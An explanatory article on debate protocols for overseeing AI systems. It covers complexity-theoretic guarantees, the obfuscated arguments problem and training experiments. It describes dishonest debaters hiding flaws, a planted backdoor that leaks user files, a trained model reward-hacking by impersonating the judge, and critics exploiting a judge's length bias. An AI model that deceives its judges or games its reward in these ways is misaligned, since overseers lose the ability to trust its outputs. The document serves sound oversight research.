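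## Can honest play be cheap in a game that is hard to solve?

A debate protocol prescribes an honest strategy for whichever player is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a protocol doubly efficient if both honest strategies run in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than the debaters. Such protocols exist, but they can only settle questions the debaters could already answer, unless one player starts with something extra, such as a proof.

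### What cheap honest play implies

Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is "yes" and Bob argues that it is "no". If the answer is "yes", honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 against every opponent. If it is "no", honest Bob limits every opponent's probability of winning to 2/5. Suppose also that both honest strategies run in polynomial time.

As with near-optimal debaters, anyone who has the two programs can then find the answer by playing them against each other. Honest Bob is one of Alice's possible opponents, so she wins each debate with probability at least 3/5 if the answer is "yes". By the same reasoning, she wins with probability at most 2/5 if it is "no". By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority result of 231 debates is right with probability at least 99%. This takes polynomial time, and nobody needs to know in advance which player is right.

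Unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in PSPACE, no protocol for a PSPACE-complete problem can let both sides play honestly in polynomial time. Doubly-efficient protocols are compatible with the hardness theorems because they produce only a limited family of games, which, like Colonel Blotto, have enormous payoff tables but are easy to solve.

Even when honest play takes little computation, a good protocol still saves the judge effort. A model might correctly predict what a lawyer would say about each of a million points in a contract, but a developer has no reason to trust those predictions without checking them. A good protocol lets the developer rely on all of them after a person has checked very few.

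The derivation fails if Alice holds a proof that the person running the programs doesn't have. Suppose she knows a solution to a long 3-SAT puzzle and claims that one exists. She can win by writing her solution down, even though finding one is NP-hard. Bob needs no proof of his own, because Alice has to show hers and he can check it.

Efficient debaters who start with a proof can settle only problems in MA, the randomised version of NP, or in its counterpart with access to human judgement. MA contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an efficient randomised checker can verify. Here, the checker can run honest Alice with the proposed proof against honest Bob. If the answer is "yes", Alice wins most of the time with the right proof, and if it is "no", Bob wins most of the time whatever the proof is.

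### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate was meant to handle arguments too long to write out. In the prime-counting debate, the players examined only one branch of a huge argument, and Bob always knew which half contained the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, even when both know the conclusion is wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

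Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests show that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but don't reveal them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X and says that there is no such factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could factor the number, because its smallest prime factor has at most 1,024 bits, so about 1,024 correct choices would identify it.

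Alice needs almost no computation to split a range in two. Bob has to factor the number, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that no polynomial-time method for this is known. If he guesses at each split instead, he will find the factor in about one debate in 2^1,024.

Bob could instead present a proof that the fast test is reliable, but Alice can claim that the proof contains an error she can't locate. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it is flawed but can't point to the flaw. Any step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be correct, and so will almost any step in Alice's argument.

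Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in a proof. They were more concerned about physics, where they found they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, the debater chooses a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process. The debater never needs to know which subclaims are false.

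Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters might disagree only about whether a step is almost certain or 96% likely, but if 30 independent steps are each 96% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 29%. A judge often has to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano think it is unreasonable to expect this.

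These examples show that people can write such arguments, but not how often the arguments would defeat a capable opponent, because nobody systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a large argument can be trusted only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it. The argument must therefore be small enough to search, or robust enough to hold unless many of its steps are wrong.

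### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate makes flaws feasible to find by having Alice write everything down. Suppose a procedure of T steps can answer the question, and some steps need human judgement. As in the debate about a circuit's output, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Alice predicts the human's answer at each step that needs one, so the judge has to ask a person at most one question.

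Honest Alice has to run the procedure only once, and honest Bob can find any wrong step by running it himself, so each needs on the order of T log T units of computation. Because Bob can find the wrong step, a procedure with a million human judgements needs only one from an actual person. An honest player wins on every question, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

If the procedure needs little memory, the players can instead use the halving debate from the PSPACE proof, which is feasible here because T is polynomial.

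People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgements. For each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes". She and Bob then draw an answer, with that probability of "yes", by combining random numbers from both so that neither can bias the draw alone. In their example, Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and says that 75% of raters would find a clear methodological flaw in one study. Bob can stop the debate and challenge this figure, and the judge then asks human raters about the study.

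This version requires that small errors in the probabilities don't affect the final answer too much. If every probability changes by at most δ, the chance that the procedure ends in "yes" must change by less than K × δ, for some number K. The number of human judgements then grows with K² and doesn't depend on T. But the constants in the proof are so large that even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements, because the judge takes 192d² × ln 100 samples, where d is 150K. A tighter analysis might reduce this number, but K can be as large as T, in which case the method saves no judgements.

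The debaters also have to produce an argument in which a person could check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, points out that such an argument may be far longer than the computation the AI system used. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, and justifying the shortcut might take as many steps as there are items in the data.

Shortening the debate by recursion brings back the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a model answers a question in 1,000 steps of its own, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. Alice could write her 1,000 steps and expand only the one Bob chooses, which takes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But she can include steps whose truth neither player knows, with a single error among them. Bob would have to expand all 1,000 to be sure of finding it, which takes the full million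 steps again.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy claims there are no factors, Bob can reveal the primes. This works only if Bob can generate questions with known answers that look just like the ones in the debate, which isn't always possible. For example, it is hard to make up even one question together with its answer if the question asks for an input that a cryptographic hash function turns into a string of a rare form. One of the researchers wrote in the comments that they didn't know how to make the protocol work in general.

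### Putting probabilities on the flaw

In prover–estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate the probability of each combination of truth values for Alice's q subclaims, rather than locate the flaw. The debate continues with the subclaim whose probability Alice disputes, and after d levels a human verdict replaces Bob's estimate.

At each level, Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability for the claim above them. Alice earns a reward if this differs from the probability Bob gave that claim earlier and she correctly predicted whether it would be higher or lower. The rewards grow from each level to the next by a factor of ρ, which measures how unstable an argument the protocol allows. This growth lets an Alice who has always told the truth recover her earlier losses when Bob's errors are revealed.

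Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims. All ten must be true for the main claim to hold, but exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim no chance. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten. Her average gain is zero because she knows no more than Bob about which subclaim is false.

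Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more general version of this. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. Alice then gains almost nothing from the later rounds and is left with a small opening reward, which on average is nearly proportional to how often her answers are right.

The protocol also has to protect honest Alice, and it relies on stability to do so. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, whenever errors occur at random and each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose an argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true. Choosing one at random and making it false gives each a 10% chance of error but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 10. A dishonest Bob could use this pattern against a true claim,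 because he would be only slightly wrong about each subclaim but completely wrong about the main claim.

The July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the first version defined stability. The old definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. In Bob's pattern, the last subclaim is certain to be false if the other nine are true, so its conditional probability changes completely even though its overall probability changes by only 10 percentage points. The old definition therefore left out the pattern that can defeat honest Alice. The new definition covers it by limiting changes in each subclaim's overall probability, but this makes fewer arguments stable.

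The protocol covers questions where either answer has a proof that a person could in principle check, if Alice can break the question into stable arguments and answer every subclaim herself. The subclaims include the original question, so again the debaters must already be able to answer it.

Bob's strategy is polynomial in most respects but exponential in q. The bound on his circuit's size grows with

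q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and η is the advantage that Alice may keep. Suppose each claim has nine subclaims, ρ is 3, there are five levels, questions are 1,000 bits long, and η is 1% of honest Alice's guaranteed payoff, which is 1/3^6, or 1/729. The formula then gives about 1.6 × 10^23 gates, ignoring constants, and each gate may run Alice's strategy.

The theorem also doesn't give a practical way to find this circuit. The proof builds it by gradient descent, and each step needs the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run this procedure. They prove that a modest Bob exists for each Alice and leave finding him to training.

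Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the result concerns Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice commits first. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, she answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly, or more than 95% when ε = 1%. But the theorem requires suitable arguments for almost every question. With ρ = 3 and five levels, stability and Alice's ability to answer the subclaims may each fail on at most about 14 questions in a million. The guarantee is also an average, so the protocol could consistently reward a wrong answer to a rare question.

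### Sampling the steps that matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simple sampling rule. Alice again breaks a claim into q subclaims, but now she states whether each one is true. Her answers, combined by an agreed rule such as a majority vote, must give her answer to the claim. Bob checks how sensitive the result is to errors. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random to debate next. After d levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

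The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible total:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

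Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. Their weights tᵢ sum to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which ones they are.

Suppose the claim is that most of 600 papers support a certain modelling assumption, and Alice says that 400 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 300 papers support the assumption, so Alice is lying about at least 100 of the 400. Bob can give each of the 400 papers a weight of 1/100. The weights add up to ρ = 4, and a paper picked at random from the 400 has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing a lie.

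Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single false entry would overturn the majority, so each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding a lie. If the protocol limits ρ to 4, Alice loses without anyone reading a paper, even if she is right.

Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of following an error through all d levels. Alice never loses when she is honest, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. On the order of ρ^d log n repetitions reduce the chance of missing a wrong answer to 1 divided by a polynomial in n. With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρ^d is 1,024, and the judge needs about 4,700 debates to catch a wrong answer with 99% probability. If each claim has 600 subclaims, the full five-level argument has about 78 trillion endpoints.

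The protocol does not reduce the work when every step in a chain of reasoning must be correct. Suppose Alice repeatedly splits a computation of T steps into two halves. Both halves must be correct, so ρ is 2, and the number of levels d is log T, which makes ρ^d equal to T. Mathematical proofs tend to have this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

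To play honestly in each debate, Alice has to find a suitable breakdown and answer q subclaims at each of d levels, which comes to 3,000 answers in the example with 600 papers. Bob has to solve a linear program with one condition for each sensitive block. There can be up to 2^q such blocks, so solving the program takes little computation only if q is small or the rule has a simple structure. A majority vote is simple in this way because only the number of errors matters.

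In the new protocol, the same sampling rule works for Bob against every Alice and on every question, whereas in prover–estimator debate his good reply depends on Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does. For Bob, this holds only approximately and only when the debate is repeated. In a single debate, if he knew where the flaw was, he would do better to go straight to it. After enough repetitions, his chance of catching a wrong answer by sampling is so close to 1 that no other strategy could improve it by much.

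They argue that dominant strategies are easier to train than Stackelberg equilibria, because neither player has to keep adapting to the other. This seems plausible, but they support it with theory rather than a training experiment.

### Why a better protocol would need more than verdicts

The factor of ρ^d is unavoidable if the judge's side can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Suppose a tree of subclaims has d levels, a sensitivity of at least ρ at every node, and a different question for the judge at every endpoint. Li and colleagues prove that there is a false version of the root claim that a checker who asks for m verdicts can tell from the true one with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability at least 90% in both cases, the checker therefore needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d verdicts, or about 819 when ρ^d is 1,024.

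The example with 600 papers shows why. Suppose a checker plans to look at m of the 400 papers that supposedly support the claim. However it chooses them, there is some set of 100 papers with at most an m/4 chance of including one that the checker looks at. If those 100 are the false ones, the checker will probably miss all of them when m is small. In a deeper tree, false entries can be placed in the same way at every level, which multiplies the factors of ρ.

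This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge needs only one verdict, because Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker and count Bob's predictions of human judgement as queries. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob may have to predict the verdict at every endpoint (there can be q^d) before he knows which one to show the judge. With the sampling rule, Bob could also reduce the judge's work by predicting the verdicts himself and presenting only a step he expects to fail, but he would still have to make about ρ^d predictions.

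The bound does not rule out protocols that use some other knowledge of how people judge. Classical interactive proofs achieve more because the verifier can use the code of the computation, but nobody has such code for human judgement. Li and colleagues also ask whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help him exploit her computational limits. Their sampling rule does not use that ability.

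The sampling rule is simple enough that the judge could run it without a second AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, develop protocols with only one prover. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Their main protocols apply to robust computations, whose output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong.

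If a computation tolerates errors in a fraction ε of its judgements, a prover who wants to change the output has to falsify more than that fraction. When ε is 5%, checking 90 judgements at random catches at least one false one with 99% probability. The prover also has to show that the rest of the computation follows from the judgements it reported. In one version, it must first commit to those judgements cryptographically, so that it can't change them after learning which ones the verifier will check. This version needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements, but it is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. A computation that tolerates this many errors has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, so the two approaches succeed for closely related reasons.

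A second debater is most useful when one error can change an argument's conclusion but someone can find that error. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that relies on an oracle. If one wrong answer can change the result and the oracle's answers follow no pattern, a lone verifier has to check them all. In doubly-efficient debate, the second debater, Bob, does this checking and the judge looks at one step.

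### What the guarantees leave to training

These results all concern strategies and equilibria, and none shows that a particular training method will produce honest debaters. The table compares their guarantees.

| Protocol | Cost of honest play | Type of guarantee | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | About T log T computation for each player, if human judgements always agree | Explicit strategies that work on every question against every opponent | Arguments too long to write out in steps a person could check |
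| Prover–estimator debate | Alice answers every subclaim; Bob's circuit is exponential in q but otherwise polynomial | A good Bob exists for each Alice, and answers are mostly right at Stackelberg equilibria | True claims with only unstable arguments, reliability on rare questions, and a usable method for finding Bob |
| Debate with sensitivity checks | On the order of ρ^d log n debates, with q answers from Alice at each of d levels | Explicit strategies that work on every question, with a small chance of missing a wrong answer | True claims with only highly sensitive arguments |

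Even where the strategies are explicit, they rely on abilities that the models must learn in training. Doubly-efficient debate assumes that both debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and the other protocols assume that honest Alice knows the answers to her subclaims.

For prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against a near-best response. They also suggest using Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked, because it falls below a known threshold if she is often wrong, though only when Bob plays well. Against a poorly trained Bob, a dishonest Alice could get a higher payoff than an honest one is guaranteed, so a high payoff alone doesn't show that her answers are right.

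## What do worst-case results imply for trained language models?

Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any person, although both games are as hard as any problem in EXP when the board can be any size. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved this for chess in 1981, and Robson for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. These games are harder than the board games of limited length in PSPACE, because the generalised rules let a game last for exponentially many moves. Since P and EXP differ, no polynomial-time program can determine who should win from every position. This result needs no unproved assumption, yet programs still play at a superhuman level, which is a good reason to be careful about applying such hardness theorems to trained models.

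### Strong play without a solution

Chess programs play on a board of 64 squares, and the theorem does not apply to a board of fixed size. They also only have to handle positions that come up in play, which have regularities that a neural network can learn. The network lets the program concentrate on a few promising moves. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) describe chess and Go as highly structured games, with enormous numbers of positions but simple rules, and note that real strategic situations are usually much less structured. Debates about law or biology may have fewer regularities than Go, so success at board games may carry over to them only in part.

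Success also means something different in debate than in chess. A chess program only has to beat its opponent, and nobody is misled if both programs overlook a forced win and the game ends in a draw. Debate relies on the outcome of play matching the value of the game. Two debaters can be far better than people and still both overlook the flaw in a false claim, which the judge may then accept.

Lechner and colleagues give a more general reason to discount worst-case results. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any machine that physics allows. Most researchers doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems efficiently in the worst case, so an AI system probably can't either, however capable it becomes. Lechner and colleagues think that AI's advantage over people more likely comes from facts it has learned about the world. AlphaFold,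 for example, seems to solve an NP-hard problem when it predicts protein shapes, probably because it has learned something about the proteins that nature produces.

Typical examples of an NP-complete problem can be very easy. One NP-complete problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Suppose the network has 1,000 points, and a coin flip decides whether to connect each pair. A program can divide the points into 250 groups of four and look for a group in which every pair is connected. Such a group needs four colours, so the program can answer "no" as soon as it finds one. Each group has a 1 in 64 chance of being fully connected, so the program finds at least one with probability 98%.

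### An opponent who helps choose the question

The argument from learning works best for questions that arise naturally. In a debate, many of the questions a debater must answer come from its opponent, who gains by finding questions the debater gets wrong.

Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved in 2005 that if P differs from NP, anyone who has the debater's code can easily find questions that the debater gets wrong. Suppose a polynomial-time program D takes a logical formula and either outputs values that satisfy it or reports that none exist. If P differs from NP, D must sometimes miss a solution. The question "is there a formula of length n, with values that satisfy it, for which D reports that none exist?" can itself be written as a logical formula, F, because a proposed example can be checked quickly. For any length n at which D makes a mistake, F has a solution. If D is run on F and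 reports that no solution exists, it is wrong about F. If D outputs values that satisfy F, those values describe another formula that D gets wrong.

The theorem shows that worst-case hardness can matter even if hard questions are rare, as long as someone is looking for them. It doesn't give a practical attack on a language model, because F has to describe D's entire computation, which for a large model is far more than fits in the model's input.

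An opponent doesn't need the debater's code if it can produce questions that are hard on average, meaning every efficient method fails on most randomly chosen examples. Cryptography depends on such questions. For example, a one-way function is quick to compute, but cryptographers believe it is infeasible to reverse for a randomly chosen input.

Suppose Alice submits a program and claims that no input will make it leak a user's files. The program applies a one-way function to its input and leaks the files if the result equals a constant. Alice computed the constant from a secret input, so she knows her claim is false. Bob can read the whole program, but he can't find the secret input and may be unable to prove that one exists.

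Bob can still point out that an honest programmer would have no reason to include such a test, and a sensible judge might agree. A rule against unexplained constants would deal with this program. But hard questions don't have to look like cryptography, as we saw with the obfuscated arguments about physics. Assumptions about which problems are hard on average can also weaken. For example, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards.

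How much this matters depends on who controls the direction of the debate. If Alice can break a claim down however she likes, she can look for subclaims that Bob can't evaluate. Protocols that limit how she breaks claims down, such as debate with sensitivity checks, give her fewer ways to hide an error, but they also reject some true claims.

### How hard is it to exploit a fixed debater?

A developer who has trained a debater may want to know how close its policy is to optimal. Exploitability measures this as the difference between the payoff an optimal strategy guarantees and the payoff the policy earns against its most damaging opponent. Calculating it requires finding a best response to the policy, and how hard this is depends on whether the policy uses randomness.

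If the debater always chooses its most probable next word, its policy is deterministic. An opponent who has the policy as a circuit can predict every reply, so it needs only a list of messages fixed in advance. We can check whether a list wins by running the debate, so finding a winning list is in NP. It is also NP-hard, for the same reason as finding a message that convinces a fixed verifier. Fixing one side of a public debate and removing its randomness therefore lowers the complexity from PSPACE to NP.

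Language models usually sample their words at random, which makes them harder to exploit because the opponent needs a plan for everything the policy might write. In the simplest case, the policy ignores its opponent and tosses coins in every round. The opponent is then playing one of Papadimitriou's games against random moves, which Feigenbaum calls games against nature, and deciding whether it can win at least half the time is PSPACE-hard. A developer could make the policy deterministic by fixing the seed of its random number generator, but a line of play that wins with one seed may lose with another.

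The earlier four-line puzzle shows the difference. A sets p and r, B sets q and s, and B wins if any line is false. If A always makes both of its variables true, B can win by making s true. If A flips a coin for each variable, B needs a rule, such as giving s the same value as r when p is true and making s true when p is false. B then wins every game in which p is true and half of the others, or 75% overall. An optimal A would never lose. With 1,000 coin flips instead of two, B might need a different reply to each of 2^1,000 histories.

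A proposed exploit is still easy to test against a random policy, because anyone can run it and count the wins without knowing the optimal strategy. If the developer assigns the sides of each question at random, both debaters face the same game, and its value is a win rate of 1/2. Suppose a new opponent beats the debater in 600 out of 1,000 debates. The opponent's true win rate is very likely above 57%, so the debater does at least 7 percentage points worse than an optimal one would.

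In Go, for example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It had learned to lead KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. KataGo's years of wins against strong players had not shown how far it was from equilibrium.

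A failed search supports a much weaker conclusion. If three million randomly generated attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million attacks of that kind would succeed. But an opponent who trains against the debater doesn't choose attacks at random, and there may still be one text that wins every time. A large failed search does suggest that the debater can withstand opponents who search in the same way with similar resources. That may be enough if a developer has good reason to think no real opponent will do better.

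### Judge accuracy without training

Published experiments on debate mostly measure win rate and judge accuracy rather than exploitability. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a debater's win rate as the share of debates it wins against a particular opponent, averaged over both assignments of sides. It defines judge accuracy as how often the judge picks the right answer when two copies of the same debater argue. Neither measure is a substitute for exploitability, because two copies of a debater each win half their debates however badly they play, and a judge can be accurate about debates between players who would both lose to a third.

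In 2024, Khan and colleagues studied debates about passages that the judge could not read. They made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model judge preferred. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Kenton and colleagues tested untrained debaters on a wider range of tasks that year. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, but only slightly better than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one reason for the small gain might be that the debaters were untrained.

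Later experiments help explain why the benefit of debate varies. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) tested five pairs of debater and weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed a solution, another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed, and the judge could see the whole problem. For three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It had no clear effect for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs tested, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

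In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it at about 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

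These experiments measure how well judges do with debaters that nobody has trained to win. Training could make the debates more informative, or it could teach the debaters to exploit the judge.

### Training debaters against a judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters by self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The task was again to answer questions about a text that the judge could not see. They measured a debater's skill by its win rate against other versions of the model from the same training. Judges became more accurate as debaters improved, but the same kind of training did not help in consultancy.

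*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured how training affected the answers themselves. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. A weaker model with frozen weights then judged whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob received the rest. During debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. They compared debate with training Alice alone against the same judge, and with training her directly on the correct answers.

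| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate between Alice and Bob | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

The first two methods differed by only about two percentage points, and the statistical analysis overstates the certainty of that difference because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The methods differed much more later in training. When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak. This is valuable for questions without known answers, where a developer can't tell when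 to stop training.

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Bob had found a better response to Alice, but it made the verdicts less informative. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When a judge has such a weakness, bringing the debaters closer to equilibrium can make the outcome worse, so low exploitability is desirable only if the debaters are honest at equilibrium.

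The same experiment includes one of the closest approximations to an exploitability test. The researchers compared versions of Alice with versions of Bob from 5% earlier or later in training. Alice's win rate against a fixed Bob rose until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob stopped improving at about 25%. They saw no clear sign of the players repeatedly adapting to each other's latest tactics. This suggests that training had settled, but all the opponents came from nearby points in the same runs, whereas the attack on KataGo succeeded because a new opponent trained against a fixed copy. Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob against a fixed Alice, but they rewarded him for identifying correct answers or for convincing the judge of the truth. Rewarding Bob simply for beating the fixed Alice would have tested her exploitability more directly.

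### Searching for the strongest critique

The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated both players' best responses without changing any weights. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model judge scored every exchange, so the researchers could calculate what would happen if the proposer picked the best of several solutions and the critic picked the most damaging of several critiques.

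The experiments used 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, and measured the proposer's win rate and how often its chosen solution was correct. On the programming questions, choosing the solution the judge rated highest raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but choosing the strongest of ten critiques gave no clear improvement over using an ordinary one. A rebuttal round improved results on programming and visual puzzles but worsened them on formal mathematics.

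The result for stronger critics is hard to interpret as evidence about equilibrium. If one critique in 1,000 would defeat a wrong solution, a critic that generates ten will find it only about 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make such a critique much more common by rewarding each success, and it can find tricks that work across many questions. In the experiment, a modest search for better critiques added little, though the questions may have been too easy to need it.

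Rewards that match the theory don't guarantee good results either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents with reinforcement learning on a version of prover–estimator debate, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They found problems with the agents' incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Training the verifier as well

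Prover–verifier training can improve the verifier in response to an exploit. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues alternated between training the verifier and training helpful and sneaky provers. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became more resistant to attack. Resistance to trained attackers is a closer measure of exploitability than judge accuracy is, but it still depends on which attacks the sneaky prover has learned.

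Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied a related method to written mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to list the errors in a proof and predict its score. The verifier could still earn full reward if it predicted the right score but listed errors that didn't exist. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores.

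The verifier's score then served as the main reward for training a proof generator. As the generator improved, the verifier often missed flaws in its proofs when run only once. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof, used the second model to confirm any errors it reported, and trained the verifier on the results. In the last two rounds of training, this process entirely replaced human labelling. Li and colleagues compare the process to debate, since one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

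Shao and colleagues measured the quality of proofs. With a large amount of computation at test time, their system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the final proofs, so the result doesn't depend on the verifier alone. But the researchers did not train a new prover to get false proofs past the final verifier, so the experiment doesn't show how exploitable that verifier is.

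The system accepted a proof with high confidence if it passed 64 separate checks. If each check had an independent 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it about once in 850 times. But the same model performed all 64 checks, so a kind of flaw that it never detects would pass all of them.
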